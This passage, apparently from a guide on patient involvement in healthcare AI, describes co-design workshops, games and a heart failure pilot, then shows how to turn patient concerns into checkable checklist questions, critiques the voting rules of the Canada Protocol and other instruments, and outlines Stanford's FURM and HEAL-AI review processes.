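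Older people took part later, when 20 of them, with an average age of 83, rated pictures of the chatbot's screens. Only 44% of their answers on comprehensibility were favourable, and they had trouble understanding the icons, a problem the professionals could hardly have noticed for them. They also ranked seven social qualities for the chatbot, putting empathy first and transparency sixth. Van Dijk and colleagues contrast this with the importance the professionals gave to privacy. But privacy wasn't among the seven qualities, so the ranking can't show that older people cared less about it.

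If a role-player raises a concern, the note-taker should record who said it and which role they were playing. Someone who has that role in real life should then say whether the concern is realistic.

### Games

Games help people who would be shy in a meeting, because the cards or the rules give everyone a turn. In AI+Hospital, a board game from the Dutch hospital UMCG, players follow a fictional patient and decide at each step whether to use AI. UMCG's *Driving the dialogue on AI in healthcare with serious boardgame AI Hospital* explains that no choice is definitely right or wrong. Fast Familiar's *The Doctor's Assistant* describes a game on a similar subject that logs players' anonymised answers for researchers. These logs could show what people chose before they heard the loudest player's reasons.

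Researchers at King's College London made ELAXIR, a set of cards that combines medical scenarios with discussion prompts. They developed the cards through a workshop with 15 members of an extended research team, a session with six patients and members of the public, and two focus groups with 17 experts (Iniesta, Ge and colleagues, 2026, *ELAXIR cards*). The share of experts who felt confident in understanding bias rose from 59% to 94%, and the share who felt confident in applying ethical principles rose from 41% to 88%.

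These are large gains, but people can leave a game confident that they understand bias and still miss it in the next tool they see. Iniesta and colleagues did not test this by giving players a flawed system and counting the faults they found, though that would be an easy experiment to run. The patients and members of the public did say that the cards made them think about ethical problems they hadn't considered before. The clearest fault they found was the size of the print on the cards, which some wanted larger.

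The makers of another card set used it on themselves. Iniesta recalls in *Connecting people with AI in healthcare through ethical and inclusive conversations* that this exposed assumptions the team had not questioned, such as who gets to decide what counts as "beneficial" AI, and led them to put more emphasis on clear language. This suggests that general cards could help developers question their own assumptions before they meet any patients.

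General cards have the same weakness as general discussion when a team is reviewing a particular tool. The team can instead write its own cards that name the tool's real inputs and staff, and ask players to write down one thing that somebody should check at the end of each round.

### Designing an ideal tool: the heart failure pilot

All the methods so far start from a tool that someone else has imagined. Patients who start from a blank page can say that the tool has the wrong purpose or the wrong user, which they may never do when reacting to a screen. However, they can also ask for things that no data could support, and they may overlook faults in the tool the hospital is about to buy.

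Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues tried this in the pilot they published in August 2026. They belonged to a European project developing a tool to predict cardiovascular risk. Such tools could help doctors decide, for instance, whether someone in the emergency department can safely go home. Eleven people with heart failure took an online course and attended a webinar about AI, then met in person for five facilitated sessions over two days. The activities followed the FUTURE-AI guideline's principles for the design phase and ended with each group designing its ideal tool. The researchers analysed recordings, surveys and what participants made.

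At first the patients did what they were used to doing, which was to comment on other people's ideas. Once they felt free to design, they went much further. They worked in two separate groups, and both arrived at much the same tool:

- It serves patients, where the original idea was a tool for clinicians.
- It takes in the whole person as well as the test results from the emergency.
- It describes risk in words, with clear next steps, and does not give a number.
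- It makes no prediction when the model can't make a reliable one.
- It explains itself in layers, and patients choose how much they want to know.

The prediction was about their own risk of dying, so they also built in emotional safeguards.

The heart failure patients produced a specification, a much more definite result than that of the diagnostic workshop, where Foresman's participants produced conditions for accepting AI, such as a doctor having the final say. The patients also had two days instead of two hours, training beforehand, one kind of tool instead of five, and a different task, any of which could explain the difference. Foresman's participants complained most often about the lack of time.

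### Would engineers have missed it?

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues conclude that patients can produce coherent designs "that a purely technical process would miss". The pilot supports the claim that patients can produce coherent designs, but it can't show that a technical process would miss them, because no technical team attempted the same task.

The agreement between the two groups makes it unlikely that one forceful patient dictated the result. But it is less impressive than it looks, because both groups had taken the same course, followed the same principles and received the same assignment. Usability, robustness and explainability are among the FUTURE-AI principles, and anyone who spends two days on them is likely to want a tool that explains its output and gives none when uncertain. Patients asked for their own ideal tool are also likely to design one for patients.

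Engineers would probably have thought of some of these features. Withholding unreliable predictions, for example, is a standard machine learning technique that researchers have studied for decades. But models are often least reliable for kinds of patients who are rare in their training data, so a tool that withholds unreliable predictions may do so most often for minorities. Patients and engineers may both miss this problem in a workshop, so a checklist should include questions about which patients get no prediction and what happens to them then.

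Ordinary consultation had already turned up other features. AI4HF, an EU-funded project on AI for heart failure, held a one-day workshop with 14 patients in Brussels in September 2023, according to European Heart Network's *First AI4HF workshop with EHN patient consultants held in Brussels* (2023). It also consulted working groups of patients and clinicians. According to a project announcement on AlphaGalileo, these groups thought that the typical heart failure patient doesn't exist, and patients wanted advice when they had symptoms such as breathlessness, not just another calculator for the risk of hospitalisation or death. These views cover much of the patient-facing, whole-person tool. The two efforts weren't entirely separate, because the European Society of Cardiology co-organised the Brussels workshop and two of the pilot's authors belong to its patient forum, but the comparison still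 suggests that patients will raise these points without designing anything.

Engineers working alone are also a weak baseline for judging co-design. *Integrating participatory research and literature review* combined published research with one online workshop for patient representatives, clinicians and experts on ethics and law, and produced 25 requirements for AI in heart failure care. A project with a limited budget is more likely to choose between that approach and a two-day co-design workshop than between co-design and involving no patients.

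The wish for a patient-facing tool is the best evidence for the pilot's conclusion, since the original concept was for clinicians. But the developers may have chosen clinicians deliberately, because an emergency doctor has to decide whom to send home whether or not patients have their own tool. If so, the patients revealed a value conflict about whom the project should serve, which is useful to know but is not a fault the developers overlooked.

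The emotional safeguards are the other good candidate. People who imagine reading their own chance of death will think about that moment more carefully than someone tuning the model. A heart failure nurse who has had hundreds of conversations about prognosis might think of it too.

Patients who say they don't want numbers may mean only certain numbers. The heart failure patients didn't want a figure for their own risk. A participant in Foresman's workshop who said "I want numbers" about scans wanted to know how accurate the software was. Someone could easily want the accuracy figure but not the personal risk figure, so a facilitator who hears "no numbers" should ask which numbers the person means before writing it down.

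In a fair test, researchers would give several groups each of patients, engineers and clinicians the same assignment, training and two days. Other patients would then judge the designs without knowing who had made them, and the researchers would count the useful features that only patients had proposed. This would cost little compared with developing the tool. The researchers could also add a known fault to the starting material, such as a model that works badly for women, to see which groups noticed. The pilot's reported designs show a lot about what patients want, but they don't identify a hidden bias in an existing model.

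The tool had not changed when the pilot was published. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues say the designs will feed back into their project. The patients pointed out that one workshop isn't enough, and that funding and rules often stop patients' ideas from reaching the final tool.

### A session for a tool that already exists

A hospital reviewing a finished product rarely has two days, and its patients can't redesign what it is about to buy. A session of a little over two hours could combine the methods that stay closest to the tool:

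| Minutes | Activity |
|---|---|
| 10 | Someone who didn't build the tool explains what it does and one way it goes wrong |
| 5 | Everyone writes down their worries alone |
| 40 | Small groups walk through a patient's journey and mark where their own care went differently |
| 10 | Break |
| 35 | The groups hear one scenario in which the tool works and its twin in which it fails |
| 15 | A developer answers questions |
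| 20 | Each person divides 100 points among the concerns, and the group discusses the biggest disagreements |

The developer joins late so that the worries are written down first. The record should show who gave points to each concern, because one that gets 60 points from one wheelchair user and none from anyone else may still be the most important.

The note-taker should write each concern as a specific event, with a person, a step in the process and a consequence. "The AI might be unfair" is too vague to check, but "A patient cancels by email, the clinic records a no-show, and her score goes up" can be checked against the hospital's inbox.

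## Turning what participants say into a checklist

After a few sessions, a team has dozens of concerns written down as specific events. It can turn them into a checklist in seven steps:

1. Code the transcripts, which means labelling each thing that someone said.
2. Group the concerns that the same evidence could settle.
3. Write each group as a question that someone can answer with evidence.
4. Name the person who must answer it and the stage at which they must do so.
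5. Vote on which questions to keep.
6. Try the draft on a real tool.
7. Revise it, and show it to the people who raised the concerns.

An invented complaint about a no-show predictor can illustrate all seven. Patients in the English pilot often reported something similar. A woman who needs an interpreter says, "I emailed to say I couldn't come, and nobody answered. Then I got a letter saying I'd missed it. Now they ring me before every appointment, as if I can't be trusted."

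### Coding and grouping

In *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020) wrote a checklist with 48 people from technology companies and used a standard method to code the interview and workshop transcripts. Two researchers labelled passages of the transcripts. They grouped the labels under more abstract ones, sorted those into categories, and drew a few themes from the categories. They discussed the themes with their colleagues while still collecting data, so what they heard early on shaped their later questions.

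The woman's complaint might get four labels that stay close to her words: "cancelled by email", "no reply", "recorded as missed" and "called because of the record". A coder in a hurry might write "communication problems" instead. The complaint would then be grouped with complaints about rude letters, and nobody reading the final checklist would think to check the clinic's inbox. Each label should also include a number for the speaker and the session, and keep the note-taker's mark for anything said in a role-play.

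Researchers tend to fit unfamiliar complaints into familiar categories. A patient or caregiver can catch this by reading a sample of the coded passages, which takes an afternoon.

Suppose other participants said that the cancellation line rang without an answer, that a letter arrived after the appointment, and that a daughter couldn't leave her mother alone. It's more useful to group these comments by what someone would have to check than by ethical principle, which might put some under "access" and others under "fairness". The unanswered phone belongs with the unanswered email, because in both cases the patient tried to cancel. The late letter needs its own question, since the evidence is in the hospital's record of what it sent and when. The daughter's reason probably isn't in any record, so someone would have to ask her.

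Grouping also keeps the list short. Madaio and colleagues describe research on airline pilots who missed critical actions because they skipped or combined checklist items that seemed redundant. Two similar questions about cancellations may therefore get less attention than one.

### Writing a question that evidence can answer

The table shows vague and checkable versions of four concerns. The woman's complaint comes first.

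| Concern | Vague question | Checkable question |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic ignores a cancellation and records a no-show | Is the attendance data accurate and fair? | Of the last 200 appointments recorded as missed, how many had the patient tried to cancel? |
| The tool works worse for some patients | Have the developers addressed bias? | What share of sick patients does the tool miss in each group, and how many patients is each figure based on? |
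| A care home tracks residents who dislike it | Does the tracker respect residents' dignity? | Can a resident switch the tracker off without asking staff, and how many did so last month? |
| Nobody asked patients about the letter explaining the tool | Have you engaged patient representatives? | Which patient representatives approved the letter, and when? |

Someone can answer "yes" to the first vague question without ever having looked at the attendance data, but they have to open the records to answer the checkable one.

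TIERRA's *AI Tool Label* for health AI, from a research group at the University of Michigan, came out of discussions with 159 people. Participants could ask for the label to state whether a tool works for all patients regardless of gender, race, ethnicity, age or disability. The sample label, for an imaginary product that detects cancer, is vague on this point. Its entry on health equity reads "Bias detection, diverse training data, regular audits, and validation", but a company could do all four and still sell a product that misses more cancers in one group than in another. The entry on opting out, which reads "No", is much clearer.

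Some concerns are hard to turn into checklist questions. *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care* says that its TREGAI checklist leaves out morality and dignity, among other things, because they are hard to put into practice. Patients may care a great deal about dignity. The question about switching off the tracker is a proxy for it, and a resident could have an off switch and still feel humiliated. The team should print the original complaint beside the question so that reviewers can tell when a satisfactory answer doesn't address it.

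There is also a case for leaving questions open. Some of the technology workers told Madaio and colleagues that an item like "Have you met this number of things?" would be easy to game, and others feared that a checklist would turn fairness into a matter of compliance. Madaio and colleagues set no numerical thresholds, used words like "scrutinize", and told teams to define their own fairness criteria, to start conversations that might not otherwise happen.

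This makes sense for a company that has yet to decide what to build. But a hospital with a finished product and a specific complaint can first find out how many cancellations it lost, and then have a much better conversation. The checklist can require this figure without using it as a pass mark. The panel can say in advance what figure would worry it, and reviewers then have to explain any result beyond that.

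### An owner and a stage

A checklist question tends to go unanswered if nobody is responsible for answering it. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)* (Kim, Hasan and colleagues, 2023) describes procedures that hospitals can use to judge whether an AI tool will worsen health inequities. When data scientists tried an early version, they asked for a list of the people and resources each step required. They also wanted instructions to "engage" a particular group changed to "seek approval from" that group. Seeking patients' approval gives them a chance to refuse, while a hospital could engage them just by sending a newsletter.

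The owner of a checklist question needs access to the evidence and enough authority to act on it. The company that sells the no-show predictor can't read the clinic's email. A receptionist can, but may have no power to change how the clinic records cancellations. The outpatient manager has both the access and the authority, so the checklist should assign the question about lost cancellations to "the outpatient manager". If it names "the hospital" instead, everyone can assume that someone else is handling it.

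The stage should be a moment when people already stop to make a decision. Madaio and colleagues asked their participants about such "pause points" and arranged the checklist by six stages of development: envision, define, prototype, build, launch and evolve. Many other AI ethics checklists group their items by principle, which makes it harder for a team to see what it has to do now.

A hospital that buys a finished product has missed most of these stages, but it can use four of its own: choosing the product, testing it locally, going live and monitoring. The question about cancellations belongs in local testing, because the software scores patients using the hospital's own attendance records. The hospital should ask it again six months after going live, since a new phone system or staff changes could make the records better or worse.

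Older frameworks give little guidance on where patients' questions belong. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (Crossnohere, Elsaid and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 14 frameworks, eight of which reported checklists. All 14 covered transparency, reproducibility, ethics and effectiveness, but only seven discussed engaging patients and other users. None discussed engagement at the validation stage, when developers find out whether the tool works. The frameworks also gave the least guidance on monitoring after launch, when patients are most likely to have complaints.

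### Voting: the Canada Protocol

In a Delphi process, a group decides which items to keep through repeated rounds of anonymous rating and revision. It suits mixed panels because people can vote without first hearing the most confident person's opinion. Mörch, Gupta and Mishara (2019) used one in *Canada Protocol* to make a checklist for AI in mental health care and suicide prevention. Their figures illustrate how the method works and how it can go wrong.

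Two researchers began by reading international reports on AI ethics, along with publications on mental health and technology, and extracted 450 possible problems. After they removed duplicates and unclear or overly technical items, 329 were left. The lead researcher then cut 285 that were not about AI, did not apply to mental health, were too technical for clinicians, or applied only to the military. A supervisor revised the remaining 44.

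One person removed 87% of the 329 recommendations before anyone voted. These cuts may have been sensible, but they mattered far more than the vote, which removed six items. If patients join only for the vote, they never see what the researchers discarded. A team that wants patients to have real influence should let them help with the sorting, or at least show them the discarded items and let them restore some.

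Sixteen people voted in the first round, an online survey in 2018. For each item, they could choose to keep it as it was, modify it or exclude it, and they had to give a reason. The rules in the methods section were these:

- An item stayed as it was if at least 80% voted to keep it.
- It went if 50% or fewer voted to keep it, or if at least 80% voted to exclude it.
- The researchers rewrote the items in between.

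If all 16 voted on an item, it therefore needed 13 votes in favor to stay unchanged. The researchers rewrote items with nine to 12 votes and dropped those with eight or fewer. The 80% rule for exclusion is redundant, because an item that 80% want to exclude has at most 20% voting to keep it and would be dropped anyway.

The rules also treat a vote to modify an item as a vote against it. If seven people voted to keep the question about lost cancellations, nine voted to modify it and nobody voted to exclude it, only 44% would have voted to keep it as it was. The question would be excluded, although all 16 people wanted it in some form. The results section gives a different version of the rules, in which the researchers also rewrote items that between 50% and 80% of people voted to modify. But it also says that they excluded items that less than 50% voted to keep, so the question would qualify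 for both rewriting and exclusion.

In the second round, the researchers sent the revised list to the same 16 people, and eight replied. Respondents could keep or exclude each item, but Mörch and colleagues report no threshold for this round.

### Why the numbers don't add up

Different parts of the paper give different totals:

| Part of the paper | Items at the start | Items at the end |
|---|---|---|
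| Abstract | 43 | 38 |
| Description of how the researchers built the list | 44 | |
| Description of the survey | 47 | |
| Results | 44 | 40 |
| The printed checklist | | 38 |

The results section also reports that 12 items stayed as they were or changed slightly, 27 were modified and six were excluded. These add up to 45, one more than the 44 items at the start.

The checklist almost certainly went from 44 items to 38, and the figure of 40 is a mistake. Before the vote, it had 12 items describing the system, eight on privacy and transparency, six on security, nine on health risks and nine on bias. The printed version has four fewer items describing the system and one fewer each on health risks and bias, which matches the six exclusions.

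The extra item in the first-round results is harder to explain. The researchers may have counted one item as both modified and excluded, since the two conditions in that section overlap, or they could equally have miscounted the kept or modified items. Mörch and colleagues don't print the votes for each item, so readers can't check.

None of this makes the 38 questions worse, but readers can't tell which concerns a panel rejected. A team can avoid the problem by publishing a one-line tally and a list of the items behind each number. For the invented no-show checklist, the tally might be "31 drafted, 4 merged into others, 5 dropped, 2 added, 24 kept".

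### Who voted, and what they expected

Mörch and colleagues report no patients or caregivers among the voters. Five of the 16 voters specialised in AI and mental health, five in other technologies and mental health, and six in suicide prevention and new technologies. Some may have had a mental illness or looked after someone who did, but they took part as specialists. The checklist nevertheless includes an instruction for developers to describe whether and how the target population helped design the system.

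Many of the items begin with "describe" or "explain". In one, developers have to explain whether there are risks of exclusion or discrimination, and a developer who hasn't looked for any can write that none are known. In another, they have to estimate the extent of the system's detection errors, but they don't have to give separate figures for different groups. A developer could complete both items honestly and still overlook a hidden bias.

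The voters rated the checklist's relevance at 4.06 out of 5 on average, but they were much less sure that anyone would use it. Three of the 16 said that AI developers would, and the other 13 were uncertain. Two said that mental health professionals would use it, while three said they would not. A team would learn more by trying the checklist on a tool than by asking for such predictions.

### What the threshold does to a minority's concern

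STANDING Together, an international project on bias in health datasets, made it harder to drop items than the Canada Protocol did. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the project asked people to rate each draft recommendation on a five-point scale from "definitely exclude" to "definitely include". It dropped an item only if at least 75% chose one of the two "exclude" options.

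The difference matters most for a problem that few people have experienced. Suppose that on a panel of 14, five people want to keep the question about lost cancellations and nine want to drop it, perhaps because they have never needed an interpreter or had an email ignored. The Canada Protocol's rules would remove the question because only 36% want to keep it, while STANDING Together's online rule would keep it because the 64% who want to drop it fall short of the required 75%.

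However, a lenient rule can fail to shorten the list. In STANDING Together's three online rounds, with 194, 106 and 71 voters, no item reached the threshold for removal. At a two-day meeting, where an item needed 70% of the votes to stay, 26 people removed three items and added one. The counts add up this time, since 30 draft items, plus one from a public consultation and one from the meeting, minus the three removed, make 29.

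Another of the meeting's rules is worth copying because it lets a small group delay a decision without giving it a veto. If 10% or more of the participants abstained, the vote didn't count and the group had to discuss the item again. Three of the 26 voters (11.5%) represented the project's committee of patients and members of the public, so they could have sent any item back for discussion by abstaining together.

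A checklist team can combine these methods by using the lenient rule in the first round, to keep rare problems, and then holding a meeting to cut the list to a length reviewers can manage. At the meeting, the team should show the votes of patients, caregivers and staff separately, as Alderman and colleagues did with their plots for each type of participant. If all the patients want a question and all the staff want to drop it, the group has found a value conflict and should discuss it before anyone adds up the votes.

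The survey also has to be usable, because people who struggle with the form can't argue for their own questions. STANDING Together provided definitions, short videos on technical concepts and audio recordings of the text, which is more work than sending out a spreadsheet.

Votes settle what reviewers should ask. They can't settle whether the clinic loses emails, however many people believe that it does.

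### Testing the draft on a real tool

Kim and colleagues tested HEAAL twice on an algorithm that predicts sepsis in children. In the first test, data scientists had to repeat similar analyses because HEAAL grouped its procedures by ethical domain and the domains overlapped. The authors rearranged the procedures around eight decisions a hospital makes when it adopts a tool. A project manager and two data scientists then tried the new version on the same algorithm. They preferred the new order but asked for guidance on how to interpret each result and what to do next.

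Authors tend to miss these faults in their own drafts. But the test was easy in one respect, because Duke Health had built the algorithm and the testers belonged to a Duke team. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that hospitals buy most of their AI from outside, and a supplier may not share the data that a procedure requires.

Testing the question about lost cancellations might reveal three problems. A clerk couldn't match unanswered calls to patients, so the clinic would have to ring some patients and ask. The manager might not know what to do with the result. And if 5% of patients need an interpreter, a sample of 200 missed appointments would include only about ten from that group.

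The last problem is the most serious. Suppose 20% of the missed appointments recorded for patients who need an interpreter were really cancellations that the clinic lost, compared with 10% for everyone else. With ten missed appointments from patients who need an interpreter and about 200 from everyone else, the margin of error on the difference is roughly 25 percentage points, so the clinic would probably not detect the difference. With 200 from each group, the margin is about seven points, small enough to show that a ten-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

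The revised item might look like this:

- **Question:** Take 200 missed appointments of patients who need an interpreter and 200 of patients who don't. In how many of each had the patient tried to cancel or rebook?
- **Evidence:** The clinic's inbox and message log, and calls to a sample of patients, with interpreters.
- **Owner:** The outpatient manager.
- **Stage:** Local testing, and again six months after the tool goes live.
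- **If the answer is unsatisfactory:** If either figure is above 5%, the hospital corrects the records before the software uses them, or explains in writing why it won't.
- **Origin:** A patient in the second session, with her own words attached.

The 5% is a choice for the panel, and another panel might reasonably choose a different figure.

The team then takes the item back to the woman and asks, "Would this have caught what happened to you?" She might say no, because her son sent the email from his account and the clerk will search for her address. She already knows about this problem, though a data scientist could also have thought of it. The team then adds that the clerk should also search by name and appointment date.

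### What other instruments ask, and where their items came from

Existing instruments already cover consent, privacy and data security, so a hospital can take those questions from them and spend its time with patients on the ones that only patients are likely to raise. General lists still need adapting. Madaio, Chen and colleagues note in *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* that resources designed for every use can be too general to help with any particular one.

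The instruments also differ in what a completed form can show. TREGAI is for research papers on generative AI. For each of ten ethical principles, researchers record which issues they discussed, what solutions they offered and where in the paper to find them. They should also justify leaving out a principle. A completed form can show that a paper discusses equity without showing that the model treats patients equitably. The authors built the checklist from a review of 193 articles, relying especially on those with a stronger focus on ethics. They describe no patient involvement and say further work should preferably include patients' perspectives.

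Madaio et al.'s finished *AI Fairness Checklist* goes further than most by requiring developers to consider whether the system should exist at all, and whether any affected group would prefer that it didn't. If they can't reduce a harm, they should consider abandoning the project. They also have to seek the views of affected groups at four of the six stages. Most of the technology workers who helped with the checklist thought seeking these views would be difficult, but the researchers included the requirement anyway. Participants were listed as product managers, engineers, designers and the like, and none as patients.

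Those participants edited a draft that researchers and colleagues had based on earlier checklists and research. In two rounds of workshops, they put notes beside items they wanted to change and coloured dots on items that would be especially easy or hard. They did not vote. The dots would be useful in a hospital too, because they show which questions staff expect to skip.

HEAAL is the most demanding of these instruments, with 37 procedures for a tool that already exists and 34 for a new one. It lists the people and data required for each procedure. Hospitals compare the tool's performance across groups of patients, set goals for reducing inequities, and later check whether they are meeting those goals. Kim and colleagues admit that hospitals won't be able to apply all of HEAAL to every tool without significant support.

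Six people, including a community representative, developed the framework, drawing on a workshop with 77 people from hospitals and partner organisations. Each of the six first read two case studies alone and listed what a hospital should examine, so the community representative could raise concerns before there was a draft to react to. But the published account merges the six lists, so readers can't tell which procedures began with the representative's concerns.

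STANDING Together's recommendations concern datasets, and Alderman and colleagues say the recommendations are meant to prompt inquiry, not to serve as a checklist. One is that developers identify in advance which groups a tool might harm, for instance by consulting people with relevant experience. Another is that they report how well the tool performs for each of those groups. A third is that the people who compile a dataset point out labels at high risk of bias, and "missed appointment" could well be such a label. Those people could follow this recommendation in good faith and never hear about the clinic's inbox, but with the woman's complaint they would know to look there.

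*PREFER-IT* is a framework for inclusive medical AI that came out of a five-day workshop with 37 experts, including some from patient advocacy. Its eight themes include fairness, representative data and inclusive communication. The themes are closer to checklist headings than to questions, so a hospital would still have to decide what to ask under each.

The patients in the heart failure pilot worked from the principles of the FUTURE-AI guideline. Their designs show what patients can do with a guideline, but not whether any patient influenced the guideline's content.

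### Which items came from patients

The table compares how people took part and whether a reader can trace any item to a patient or caregiver.

| Instrument | Who took part | At what stage | Vote | Items traced to patients or caregivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada Protocol, Mörch and colleagues | 16 specialists, then eight of them | After researchers had cut the list to 44 | 80% to keep unchanged, 50% or less to drop | None, and no patients reported |
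| Fairness checklist, Madaio and colleagues | 48 technology workers | Interviews during drafting, then two rounds of editing | None | None, and no patients listed |
| TREGAI, *Generative artificial intelligence and ethical considerations in health care* | The authors, using published articles | Throughout | None described | None, and no patients described |
| HEAAL, Kim and colleagues | 77 workshop participants and six developers, one a community representative | From the first list of concerns | None reported | No trace published |
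| STANDING Together, Alderman and colleagues | Up to 194 online voters, 26 at a meeting, and a committee of 12 patients and members of the public | From before the first vote to the final meeting | 75% to drop online, 70% to keep at the meeting | None named by the public members |
| *PREFER-IT* | 37 experts, including patient advocacy | A five-day workshop | None mentioned in the abstract | None in the abstract |
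| Michigan label, TIERRA | 159 participants in community discussions | After TIERRA had supplied ten items | Ranking, group consensus and a survey | Priorities and five added questions |

STANDING Together involved the public most thoroughly. Members of the public made up 15.6% of the online voters on average, and the committee helped to approve the first long list of recommendations. In *Exploring patient and public participation in the STANDING Together initiative* (Gath, Leung and colleagues, 2024), the public members say they helped to design the consensus process and the study protocols and to write the publications. One remarks, "we weren't here just for decoration!" They do not name a recommendation that came from one of them.

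An appendix to Alderman and colleagues' paper records what happened to each item and how its wording changed, which is more detail than most projects provide. One item came from the public consultation, but anyone could respond to that, including researchers, so the item can't be counted as a patient's idea unless the record also shows that a patient proposed it.

The Michigan label comes closest to a visible trace, and it shows participants' ideas getting lost. People sorted ten items that TIERRA had supplied into "most important", "important" and "other information". Privacy, health equity, and safety and effectiveness came out on top. Participants also raised questions of their own:

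- Who is funding the tool?
- Will it affect what patients pay?
- Who is liable if it causes harm?
- Does the developer have a conflict of interest?
- How does it compare with ordinary care?

None of these appears on the sample label, which covers the ten supplied items and the tool's intended use. There may be good reasons for the omissions, such as lack of space, but TIERRA gives none. The participants influenced the order of the label more than its contents. They were members of the public, and TIERRA doesn't report how many were patients or caregivers.

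Patients may have influenced a checklist even when no question can be traced to them. People in a good discussion build on each other's ideas, so a single question may come from several of them. The public members of STANDING Together also influenced things that a list of items would not show, such as how the vote worked. Some patients may not want anyone to connect a painful story with a published question.

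A team can list several origins for one checklist item and identify speakers only as "a patient" or "a caregiver". It can also mark the questions that were in an existing checklist before the first session, so that readers don't credit patients with introducing standard topics such as informed consent. Without such marks, readers may not be able to tell whether patients helped write the checklist.

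Madaio and colleagues cite a non-AI medical checklist, on low blood pressure during dialysis, that researchers designed with patients, nurses and doctors. The participants commented on individual items and on tensions between the ideas behind them. Dialysis patients typically watch staff at work for hours at a time, several times a week. But patients often don't know when an AI tool is being used, so a team may have to show them how it works before they can say which of their experiences it might explain.

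## Using the checklist in a hospital's review of AI tools

A checklist's effect depends on the rules about who must answer it, who reads the answers, and who can stop the tool. Suppose the outpatient manager, answering the question about lost cancellations, finds that 60 of the 400 patients the clinic recorded as missing an appointment had tried to cancel. If the hospital has already bought the no-show predictor, she'll probably file the form and the clerks will start phoning patients. If a committee has to see her answer before anyone signs the contract, the clinic has a reason to correct its records first.

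### Stanford's review

Stanford Health Care, a Californian hospital system, reviews every AI tool that someone proposes to use there. Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, call the review a FURM assessment, for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". It begins when a clinician, researcher or vendor brings a proposal to the hospital's data science team, and it has three stages:

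1. **What and why.** Reviewers define the problem, simulate how much good the tool could do with the staff available, project its finances, and look for ethical problems.
2. **How.** They plan the installation and name the people who will own the tool's budget, its software and its place in clinical work.
3. **Impact.** They plan how to test and monitor the tool. The model first runs silently, so that nobody acts on its output, and then for real.

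For the ethical part of the first stage, reviewers interview developers, clinicians, patient representatives and sometimes administrators. Seven principles guide the questions:

| Principle | What reviewers ask, for example |
|---|---|
| Responsibility | Who answers for the model's performance once it is in use? |
| Equity | Do the data fairly represent this hospital's patients, and might the model work better for some groups? |
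| Traceability | Are the methods transparent, and can someone audit them? |
| Reliability | Has anyone tested the model's safety in a similar setting? |
| Governance | Can staff detect harm and switch the model off? |
| Nonmaleficence | What evidence is there that patients will do better, and could they do worse? |
| Autonomy | What should the hospital tell patients about the model? |

The first five match the principles that an advisory board recommended to the US Department of Defense in 2019, and the other two are standard in medical ethics. Callahan and colleagues don't describe patients helping to choose them.

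The questions are also broad, like many in the Canada Protocol. But an interview allows follow-up questions, which a form doesn't, and a checklist written with patients would supply good ones. The question about lost cancellations would go under equity, and the interviewer would ask to see the figure.

The reports go to the Data Science Executive Committee, a group of hospital and medical school leaders. The committee meets monthly to consider them and chooses which tools to take further.

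In 2024 the data science team had enough staff for one assessment a month and hoped to bring three to five projects a year to deployment. It sometimes did only part of the review. For example, when the hospital wanted to try GPT-4 for drafting replies to patients' messages, the team assessed the ethics but skipped the simulation and the financial projections. Other hospitals will need a similar way to decide which tools get a full review.

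Paying patients for their time is a small part of the expense. At the British rate of £35 an hour, a two-hour focus group with four patients would cost £280. Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of over $200,000 for integrating one model into a workflow.

### Where patients come in

The Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI) now does the ethical part of Stanford's review. Michelle Mello, a professor of law and health policy, and Danton Char, an anaesthesiologist and bioethics researcher, direct the lab. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, a small team with little technical knowledge of machine learning should be able to finish an assessment within 30 days.

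The team first interviews the people proposing the tool to learn how it works and where it would fit into care. It then interviews eight to ten people in all, drawn from the proposers, the staff who would use the tool, and patients. Topics include benefits, risks, privacy, consent, cost and bias. The team looks especially for differences in what these groups want.

Members of a standing patient panel also discuss the tool in a focus group of four. According to HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel*, they first receive a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. They then think aloud on a moderated Zoom call about what could go wrong and what they would want done about it. The lab asks them, for instance, how a predictive tool should balance false alarms against missed cases, which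 developers would otherwise decide.

The team analyses the transcripts and drafts a report. The whole panel can suggest changes, and a group of AI ethics experts checks whether the report is complete and its recommendations are strong enough. The final version goes to the proposers and the hospital, and the executive committee decides.

Showing the draft to the whole panel partly makes up for the focus groups being small. Four people picked at random have only a 19% chance of including anyone from a group that makes up 5% of patients, compared with 40% for ten. However, people reacting to a draft may not think to raise a problem it doesn't mention.

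The panel has no vote. In Delgado's terms, its members are mostly consulted, with some collaboration when they revise the draft. HEAL-AI also coaches the proposers to make "the strongest possible case" for their plan. This probably gets more problems fixed, because people take advice more readily from someone who is helping them. But it also means the people looking for reasons to refuse a tool are helping its proposers get it accepted.

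### Ten members or fourteen?

The lab's website describes a panel of ten volunteers who joined in autumn 2024. *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, an April 2026 editorial that summarizes Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), gives the number of patients recruited as 14. Both figures can be right if the lab has recruited 14 people in total but had ten on the panel when it wrote the page. Neither account explains whether four people joined later or dropped out.

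The two accounts also differ on how often the focus groups meet, but this is easier to explain. According to the summary, the groups meet monthly, while according to the website, members take part every couple of months. If one group of four met each month, each member would take part about every two and a half months with ten members, or every three and a half with 14.

How the lab recruited its members probably affects its findings more than whether there are ten or 14 of them. It found them through the hospital's existing programme for patient and family volunteers, trained them in person, and pays them. They differ in health conditions, disability, race, age and profession, and some had long careers in computer science. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption* (2026) describes one member, Eric Gries, as "handpicked". He cared for his wife while she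 had a mechanical heart pump and then a transplant, and later for his brother-in-law through another transplant. Someone with that experience will know a great deal about how the hospital works, but is less likely to know what happens to people who never manage to get an appointment.

### From a concern to a recommendation

Callahan and colleagues published the assessment of one tool almost in full, with figures removed. The tool estimates the risk that a patient aged 50 or over has peripheral artery disease, which narrows the arteries to the legs and can lead to amputation if doctors find it late. A high score alerts the patient's doctor, who can confirm the diagnosis by comparing blood pressure at the ankle and the arm.

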